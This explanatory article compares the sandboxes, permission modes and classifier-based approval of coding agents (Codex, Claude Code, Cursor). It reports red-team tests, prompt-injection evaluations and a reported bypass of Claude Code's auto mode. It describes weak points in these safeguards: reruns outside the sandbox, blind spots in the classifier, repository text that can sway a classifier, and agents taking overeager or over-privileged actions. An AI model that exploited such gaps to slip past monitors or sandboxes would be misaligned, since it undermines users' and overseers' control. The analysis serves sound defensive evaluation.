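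Some people on the user forum are tired of confirming routine commands, while others want Codex to ask before it changes anything. In *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, one user prefers Auto-review because it needs little involvement.

Other users keep the default modes but allow network access. In its slides, a UT Austin course tells students never to make full access their default and to add writable folders one at a time. But the configuration it gives them turns on network access, with a note that package installs fail without it. The sandbox then limits only where commands can write.

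## Claude Code's sandbox: available but off by default

Claude Code's sandbox uses much the same operating system features as Codex's, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. On a new installation, every shell command Claude runs has the developer's full access to the machine, and approvals are the main protection.

### From asking first to a sandbox

When Anthropic released the sandbox on 20 October 2025, Claude Code asked the user for permission before changing a file or running a command, except for a few commands treated as safe, such as `echo` and `cat`. Anthropic introduced the sandbox to reduce approval fatigue by replacing many of those prompts with a fixed boundary. Commands run without a prompt inside the boundary, and the user is notified when one tries to go outside it.

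The company reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. It didn't explain how it counted them, how many people took part or which folders and domains they had already allowed. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevents, since a developer who skips all approvals would cut prompts by close to 100% and have no protection.

The comparison is also out of date, because Anthropic measured the reduction in prompts against the old ask-first design. Auto mode has since become the default and removed many prompts in a different way.

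Users have had to turn the sandbox on themselves since its launch, when Anthropic told them to run the `/sandbox` command. In October 2026, Anthropic still described it as "off by default". A choice in the `/sandbox` panel applies only to the current project, so a developer who turns the sandbox on in one repository may still run unsandboxed commands in the next. To turn it on for every project, users have to add a line to their own settings file.

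### What the boundary covers

The user chooses between two sandbox modes with the same file and network limits. Auto-allow mode runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, while regular permissions mode keeps the usual prompts.

A sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Within those folders, the sandbox blocks changes to files that could run code later or loosen Claude Code's settings, including shell startup files and git hooks. Unlike Codex, which protects the whole `.git` folder, Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside it, so ordinary commits should work in the sandbox.

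Commands can still read most of the machine, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name each file they want blocked. Users can also mask a credential, which gives the command a placeholder. The proxy then inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts, much as the credential proxy does in Claude's cloud sessions. Masking depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask a credential file and blocks it instead, so tools that sign in with that file stop working.

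The list of allowed domains starts empty. In Manual mode, a command that tries to contact a new host waits inside the sandbox while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude lists the extra hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command.

Claude's file tools run outside the sandbox, so blocking a file in the sandbox settings doesn't hide it from Claude. For example, if a user adds the SSH folder to the sandbox's list of blocked reads, a sandboxed command can't print a key stored there, but Claude's Read tool is subject only to the permission rules. A `Read` deny rule is the better choice because it applies to the Read tool and, according to Anthropic, Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's configuration.

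Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, so a malicious MCP server could read the key and send it out even when the sandbox is on.

### A test run that needs a database

Suppose a developer on Linux uses Manual mode with the sandbox in auto-allow mode. They ask Claude to fix a failing test, and the test suite needs a PostgreSQL database already running in a container on the same computer.

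Claude runs `npm test`, and no prompt appears because the command is sandboxed. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself. The tests can't reach the database through that address, so they fail with a connection error.

The harness returns the error to the model. Claude may conclude that the sandbox caused the error and ask to rerun the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. Claude Code then shows the user a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)".

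If the user refuses, the database tests can't run, and Claude has to find another way to check its work. If the user approves, the whole command runs outside the sandbox, even though the user only wanted to allow one connection. The tests can then reach the database, but they and every package the test suite loads also get the user's full access to files and the network.

Claude Code can allow a new website without taking the command out of the sandbox, but a local database is harder to allow. On Linux, the documented fix is to exclude the command from the sandbox. On macOS, a setting allows local connections, but it opens every port on `localhost`, including those of services that don't require a password.

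The permission mode determines who decides whether a failed command can run again outside the sandbox.

| Permission mode | Decision on the rerun |
| :- | :- |
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user decides |
| Auto | The classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | The command runs without review |

A saved allow rule for `npm test` would also approve the rerun without a prompt. The user can prevent this by adding a rule that always triggers a prompt for `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, even in auto and `bypassPermissions` modes.

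"Strict sandbox mode" turns off reruns, but commands the user has excluded still run outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could turn reruns back on even if the user had disabled them in their own settings.

### When the sandbox cannot start

If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code continues without it by default. Linux users need to install bubblewrap and socat, a program that relays network traffic to the proxy. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2 to use it.

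In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Code "shows a warning" before running commands without the sandbox. The October version describes the same fallback but doesn't mention a warning. A developer who copies their settings to a new Linux machine and forgets to install bubblewrap could therefore believe that commands are confined when they aren't. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable, and an administrator can impose it.

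The sandbox can also fail after it has started. In a container with few privileges, bubblewrap may be installed but unable to create the isolated view of running processes that it needs, so sandboxed commands fail with an error. A weaker mode avoids the error by using the container's existing view, but Anthropic recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation.

Users can check the sandbox by asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create a file in the home folder. If the sandbox is working, the command should fail, and the user should decline any offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt is not a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

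### What `--dangerously-skip-permissions` skips

The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag starts Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The flag removes review for nearly all actions and lets Claude write to files that other modes protect, such as `.bashrc` and the contents of `.git`. Deny rules still apply.

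A few actions can still produce a prompt:

- actions that match a rule telling Claude Code to ask
- tools that need an answer from the user, and connectors that an organisation has set to require approval
- `rm` or `rmdir` commands that would delete a critical location, such as the home folder, the project folder or the root of the file system

The deletion check also catches some commands that look harmless. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes the contents of whatever folder the variable `DIR` names, but if the variable is empty, it starts deleting from the root of the file system. In a terminal session, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. In a non-interactive run, where there is normally nobody to ask, it refuses immediately.

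This check helps prevent accidents, but it covers only `rm` and `rmdir` commands that Claude Code recognises. A Python script could delete the same home folder without triggering it. Since version 2.1.311, users have also been able to turn off this last deletion prompt with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic tells them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they don't mind losing.

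Anthropic does make the mode somewhat harder to turn on. The first time someone starts an interactive session with it, Claude Code shows a dialog where they must accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code saves the answer, so later sessions normally skip the dialog. A repository's settings can't start a session in this mode, so a downloaded project can't use them to turn off the user's approvals.

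On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also won't start in this mode as root (the administrator account) or through `sudo`, which grants administrator powers. The only explanation in the error message, reproduced in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, is "security reasons". The concern is probably that a mistake made as root could change almost any file on the system, including files an ordinary user can't change. Claude Code skips the check inside a sandbox it recognises. In other containers, people have to set up an ordinary user account before using the flag.

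The flag doesn't turn off a sandbox that the user has enabled, but it weakens the sandbox because commands can then connect to unlisted hosts and rerun outside it without a prompt.

Users can close those gaps with stricter settings. `strictAllowlist` blocks unlisted hosts, and strict sandbox mode prevents reruns. Users also need `failIfUnavailable`, or a missing program could leave them without a sandbox or approvals. Even then, Anthropic considers the Bash sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work, because it covers only shell commands.

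### Is a sandbox too much work?

Anthropic comes closest to explaining why it leaves the sandbox off in its account of how it built auto mode. There it called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and "anything requiring network or host access breaks isolation". Anthropic was explaining why developers needed another way to avoid prompts, not defending the default, but the same drawbacks would also be a reason not to turn the sandbox on for everyone.

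Its troubleshooting guide shows that the maintenance is real. Several common tools fail in the sandbox, and many of the fixes weaken it.

| Tool or task | Problem in the sandbox | Documented fix | Effect on isolation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Jest, a JavaScript test runner | Its file watcher is incompatible | Run it with `--no-watchman` | None |
| Docker | Incompatible | Exclude the Docker commands needed | Those commands get full access |
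| GitHub's `gh` and Google's `gcloud` on macOS | They may reject secure connections | Exclude each tool | The tool gets full access and can use its stored credentials |
| Git over SSH on macOS | It can't connect through the proxy | Switch to HTTPS or exclude git's network commands | HTTPS keeps the sandbox; excluded commands can reach any host |
| Most database clients | They ignore the proxy | Exclude the command that needs the database | The command gets full access |

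If a user excludes `docker compose *` from the sandbox, Claude can edit the project's Compose file and then run it outside the sandbox. The exclusion stops working if Claude puts a `cd` command in front, because Claude Code then keeps the whole line in the sandbox. The same Docker command may therefore work once and fail the next time.

Codex has similar problems but keeps its sandbox on by default, even though some frustrated users switch to full access. Most actions in OpenAI's internal sample stayed inside the sandbox, and Anthropic's 84% reduction suggests that most commands can work within one. Both results come from the companies' own staff, who may find a sandbox easier to configure than other developers do.

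Claude Code's reruns weaken the maintenance argument for people who use Manual mode. Without the sandbox, they would have to approve most commands. With auto-allow, commands that work inside the sandbox run without a prompt, and when one fails, the user can approve a rerun outside it without having configured anything in advance. These users see some failed attempts but get many fewer prompts.

The argument is stronger for auto mode, where the classifier already removes most prompts. Turning on the sandbox saves the user little time and makes some commands fail, but it limits the damage when the classifier approves something harmful. Users will notice the failed commands more often than the protection, which may help explain why Anthropic has changed the default approval mode but left the sandbox off by default.

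The software company makandra calls the sandbox's default configuration "fairly relaxed" in *Claude Code Sandbox* and has a separate guide to restricting it.

Another obstacle is that Anthropic has no sandbox for native Windows, whereas OpenAI built a separate one. Anthropic could still enable its sandbox by default on macOS, where it needs no extra software, and on Linux machines with the required packages. The maintenance burden justifies an easy way to make exceptions, but Codex offers one and still turns its sandbox on by default.

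## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of approval prompts

When the sandbox is off, Claude Code relies mainly on its approval step. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, handles that step instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default after concluding that many users approved prompts without reading them.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It didn't explain the rise, which could reflect users paying less attention, better-behaved models or a change in who uses the tool.

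A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands, but it compares them with plans, in which Claude describes its intended changes before making any. Users reject 39% of plans, so they do object when they have something to read. However, users often reject a plan because they want a different design, which has little to do with safety.

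Settings files are better evidence because they record a user's decision to stop being asked for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow rule by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly any command; in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

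Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Those are very different choices, since someone who clicks "don't ask again" for `npm test` still sees prompts for other commands.

The clearest sign of opting out is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A few heavy users could account for many of these sessions, so the share of users who start in this mode may not be 25%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran inside a container or virtual machine, where it considers the mode acceptable.

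### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's March account of the design. The first tier contains read-only tools, such as file reads and searches, and commands the user's own rules allow. Claude Code suspends the broadest of those rules in auto mode, including ones that permit any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

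The second tier contains edits to project files, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

When Claude fixes a failing test, for example, it reads and edits the source files without review. The classifier must approve running `npm test` unless the user has a rule for that command. It must also approve installing a package that the project already lists, but the default rules permit this.

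Even a narrow allow rule can let a harmful command through, such as when a rule for one script also matches that script run with a destructive option the user didn't foresee. The `classifyAllShell` setting, described in Anthropic's configuration guide, sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for the classifier's decision.

Current versions make some exceptions to the tiers. Edits to sensitive files, such as git's own data and shell startup scripts, go to the classifier even when the files are in the project. Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time Claude's file tools try to read something outside the project.

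### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code leaves out Claude's own prose, so a persuasive explanation from Claude can't influence the decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, which is where planted instructions usually enter a session. For example, if instructions on a web page lead Claude to send a file of passwords to a stranger's server, the classifier sees an upload that the user didn't ask for but doesn't see the page.

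This missing context can also cause mistakes. If Claude looks up a job number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the search or Claude invented it. Anthropic tried including Claude's prose and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. In OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, by contrast, the reviewer receives relevant tool results.

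The classifier now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude. This file often comes with the repository, so text the user didn't write can still reach the classifier. Anthropic has blocked a more direct route by making Claude Code ignore any classifier rules in a repository's settings files.

### How it decides

The classifier reviews an action in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "block", it reviews the same material again and reasons through the decision. Because the second stage runs only on flagged actions, it can overturn a block but can't catch an action that the first stage wrongly allowed.

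Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary prose and ranks them. "Hard deny" rules apply whatever the user asks, and the built-in one blocks sending private data to outsiders. "Soft deny" rules block destructive actions such as production deployments and force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history on the server. A listed exception or a specific request from the user, such as "force-push this branch", can override a soft rule, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" can't.

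In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remotes, the servers that git pushes to. It therefore blocks routine uploads to an organisation's other servers and storage until the organisation describes them.

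Anthropic has also changed the default rules since launch. The March rules, as excerpted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode for Claude Code*, blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. The current rules allow these pushes unless something else about them is suspicious. They also block Claude from starting another agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox.

A separate program on Anthropic's servers, which the company calls a probe, scans tool results for prompt injections. If it finds one, it adds a warning and still passes the text to Claude. A planted instruction can do harm only if it redirects Claude despite this check and the classifier then accepts the resulting action.

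Claude can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, its actions while it works and its report when it finishes. The first check is needed because Claude's instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be while the subagent works, so a task that Claude invented would look as if the user had authorised it.

### What happens after a block

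When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives Claude the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. Claude usually finds one or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

In a non-interactive run, there is usually nobody to ask. According to the March account, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. In Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and Claude keeps working.

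If a review ends without a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas by default it carries on when the sandbox can't start.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops that message, the restriction disappears. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

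### Anthropic's March tests

Before the launch, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

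The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because a mode that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be hard to use.

Anthropic ran these tests itself. The 10,000 tool calls came from its own employees, whose projects and habits may differ from other developers'. The 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

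A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the classifier could do worse on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't mentioned a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

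Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and called this evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". Unless Gusto checked what the classifier had blocked, mistakes alone could explain much of that figure. At the 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

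### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is a controlled study it funded. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

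The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one in ten dangerous commands (110) got past both the tester and the classifier. Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

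Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, not recognised the danger or had little reason to care.

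The last possibility limits what the study can show about developers at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose and may not have known which commands were normal there. Anthropic's account doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't compare how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands.

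The gap is still large enough that auto mode very likely catches more than someone who approves prompts out of habit, but the study doesn't show that it catches more than an engineer who reads each command before it runs on a production database.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action.

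Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual and auto mode sessions it flagged. If its systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher overall rate whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

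Users also chose their own mode, so early adopters of auto mode may have been more experienced or reserved it for less sensitive work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't separate the classifier's effect from these differences.

### Apollo Research's attacks on the classifier

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial. Anthropic doesn't say whether it paid Apollo. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broader range of failures.

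Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

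Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures include attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes would have left its miss rate at about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, at least ones designed by the same company.

Apollo's attacks were deliberately more malicious than Claude's normal behaviour, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions.

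### Trajectory Labs' prompt injections

Anthropic commissioned a second evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tested complete coding agents. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios with instructions hidden in content that the agent read. It withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud.

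| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` (average for the latest models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

No attacks succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The average success rate with `bypassPermissions` was 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. More attacks succeeded against Codex without Auto-review, which cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

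The comparison between the companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. It tested the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and none of the tested agents had faced them before. The results therefore measure resistance to a fixed set of attacks, not to an attacker who studies auto mode and adapts. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a success rate of about 4% in new scenarios.

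### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23–27 March 2026, at first only to customers on the Team plan (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic presented the mode as a safer alternative to skipping all permissions but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

In early June, Anthropic made auto mode available to people who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, but they had to turn it on themselves.

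On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on those plans for the extra tokens the classifier uses. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the change. It reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether the same people shipped more after switching, so the difference may be because the most active developers adopted auto mode first.

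In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. In November, Anthropic changed the setup assistant for Managed Agents, its service for building agents, so that new agents' built-in tools get a similar policy called "Judge risky actions".

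Auto mode is now also the default for Enterprise and API users of Claude Code. As of late November, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in version 2.1.283 or later start in auto mode on every plan and provider. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do non-interactive runs in recent versions. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

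### A reviewer is not a boundary

Willison objected to auto mode on the day it launched. He distrusts AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", so the same attack may fail once and succeed later. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on file and network access.

A low miss rate per action can still add up to a high risk when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be about 20% after three attempts and 77% after twenty attempts spread across a session. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier may reject similar commands for the same reason, so these figures only illustrate how the risk can accumulate.

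Willison also pointed out that the default rules let Claude install packages that a project already lists. If an attacker compromises one of those packages, the installation would look ordinary to the classifier, as it would to a user reading an approval prompt.

After the August announcement, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he noted that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to bypass auto mode, and agreed with him that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

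Anthropic concedes much of this in its written guidance, where it states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it defended the 17% miss rate by arguing that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who skips all permissions, while acknowledging that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

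Some Anthropic employees have been less cautious. In an interview that Willison quotes, Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

The March defence of auto mode assumed that its users would mainly be people who would otherwise skip permissions. As a default, it also applies to new users who might have read their approval prompts. Anthropic's study supports making auto mode the default if most of those users would have stopped reading the prompts anyway. The study doesn't rebut Willison's case for a sandbox, since a classifier and a sandbox can run together.

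The classifier and a sandbox also catch different problems. The classifier reads what the user asked for, so it can stop an unwanted branch deletion that a sandbox would allow. If the classifier wrongly approves a malicious script, a sandbox still limits what the script can do.

### What a review of approval designs found

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) used public documents to compare 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code and Codex. They found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent worked, and 16 let users set limits on what the agent could reach.

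The researchers found no production system that used what they call risk-adaptive screening, in which the system approves low-risk actions automatically and asks the user about dangerous ones. They cite RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. They also found no production system in which a model checked each action against the user's request.

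Auto mode was already in preview by then and comes close to both ideas. Wang and colleagues don't discuss it, perhaps because it was so new. Their finding no longer describes the market, since auto mode is now a default, Codex offers Auto-review, and Cursor also uses a classifier.

Auto mode still differs from the design they recommend, in which the user makes the final decision about risky actions. Claude Code normally blocks the action and leaves Claude either to find another approach or to ask the user for permission, so the user decides only some of these cases.

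Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace the user, because requests are often vague and only the user knows some of the information needed to interpret them. Anthropic's March results support this, since most of the misses it examined came from misreading what the user had agreed to. But Anthropic's study of testers suggests that asking the user more often wouldn't help either.

Less frequent prompts might work better. Wang and colleagues compare the problem with browser security warnings, which most people ignored until designers made them simpler and less frequent. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command among routine prompts, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded if Claude Code had interrupted them only for actions the classifier flagged as risky.

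## Code editors: Cursor, VS Code and Zed

Many developers use an agent built into their code editor, and sandbox defaults differ between editors. Cursor's recommended mode runs shell commands in a sandbox where it can and sends most other actions to a classifier. Zed turns its sandbox on for everyone and asks the user about exceptions. Microsoft's VS Code leaves the sandbox off by default for its GitHub Copilot agent and relies on approvals instead.

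### Cursor's move from allowlists to a sandbox

Cursor's agent used to have an allowlist of commands it could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a notice about version 2.0, explains that many of these lists were too broad. Some users had allowed `zsh`, which can run any other command, or `find`, a search tool that can also delete files. Cursor decided a sandbox would work better than more detailed rules.

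The first version, for macOS, let sandboxed commands read most of the disk and write to the workspace and `/tmp`. They had no network access and couldn't open files listed in `.cursorignore`, which hides files from the agent. Any access beyond these limits needed the user's approval. Users could still choose "Ask Every Time" to approve every action.

Cursor deprecated that option on 22 May 2026, and new users can no longer choose it. On the same day it merged the "Run in Sandbox" mode into its Allowlist mode. A week later it released Auto-review as the recommended default. Cursor tells people who want the old behaviour to use Allowlist mode with an empty list. They presumably also have to turn off sandboxing, because Allowlist mode can run sandboxed commands that aren't on the list. OpenAI made a similar change in August when it retired Codex's `untrusted` policy, so users of both products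 now need a workaround to approve each command.

### What Auto-review checks, and in what order

In Auto-review, Cursor immediately runs any action on the user's allowlist. It runs other shell commands in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and sends everything else to the classifier.

For example, an agent fixing a test might run `git status`, which the user has allowed, and then `npm test`, which runs in the sandbox. If it then tries to install a tool for the whole computer, the classifier reviews the command because it has to write outside the workspace. The classifier also reviews web fetches and calls to MCP servers that aren't on the allowlist, since the sandbox covers only shell commands. If a sandboxed command fails because of a restriction, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews that request too.

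Cursor runs the classifier on its own servers with a small model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can read files on the user's machine before deciding, so it can open a script called `deploy.sh` and find a harmful line that the command doesn't show. But an attacker could plant text in the same file to mislead the classifier.

After the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. Cursor prompts the user only if the agent decides the action still makes sense, so the agent under review has some control over whether the user gets to decide.

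Users can give the classifier instructions in plain English, such as "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first." A repository can include its own instructions, which Cursor combines with the user's, and its own sandbox settings, which take priority over the user's. A downloaded project could therefore encourage the classifier to be more permissive, or could add domains that sandboxed commands can reach. Team policies and Cursor's built-in rules still apply. Claude Code ignores classifier rules in a repository's settings, so a project can't influence its classifier this way.

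Cursor's "Run Everything" mode removes both the sandbox and the classifier, so every command runs with the user's full access. It also ignores the setting that limits which files the agent can read. Cursor has separate protections against deleting files, changing files outside the workspace and using the browser. It says these can require approval even when a mode would run an action automatically. But it says Run Everything "runs every call without checks", so users can't rely on those protections in this mode.

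Unlike Codex, Cursor has no mode that skips every prompt while keeping the sandbox on. A user who wants a guarantee of no prompts has to run Cursor without the sandbox.

### Why Cursor chose Seatbelt

In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) and two colleagues at Cursor describe four options they considered for macOS.

Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, so it couldn't have used Apple's tools to build Mac or iPhone apps. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. App Sandbox, which Apple designed for apps in its store, would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run. A program the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust macOS gives to Cursor.

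Seatbelt avoids these problems because it restricts ordinary Mac programs as they run, along with any programs they start. Cursor writes a new Seatbelt profile for each situation, using the workspace's settings, the administrator's settings and `.cursorignore`. Apple deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool in 2016, but Chrome, Codex, Claude Code and Zed also still depend on Seatbelt. If Apple removed Seatbelt, Cursor and the other three coding agents would need a new Mac sandbox.

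On Linux, Cursor built its own sandbox from Landlock and seccomp because no existing open-source project supported `.cursorignore`. The sandbox places a layer over the workspace in which locked copies replace the ignored files. Finding and replacing those files is the slowest part of starting the sandbox.

### Teaching the agent why a command failed

A sandboxed command often fails with an ordinary error, such as "permission denied", and the model may not identify the sandbox as the cause. Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark and found that sandboxed agents often retried the same failing command repeatedly without requesting more access.

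Cursor fixed this by changing the text the model receives, without retraining it. The shell tool's description now lists the sandbox's limits and explains how to request more access. When a command fails, the result includes the restriction responsible and sometimes a recommendation to ask for wider permissions. Haugland and colleagues report that agents then recovered much better and that benchmark scores improved "significantly", but they don't give the scores.

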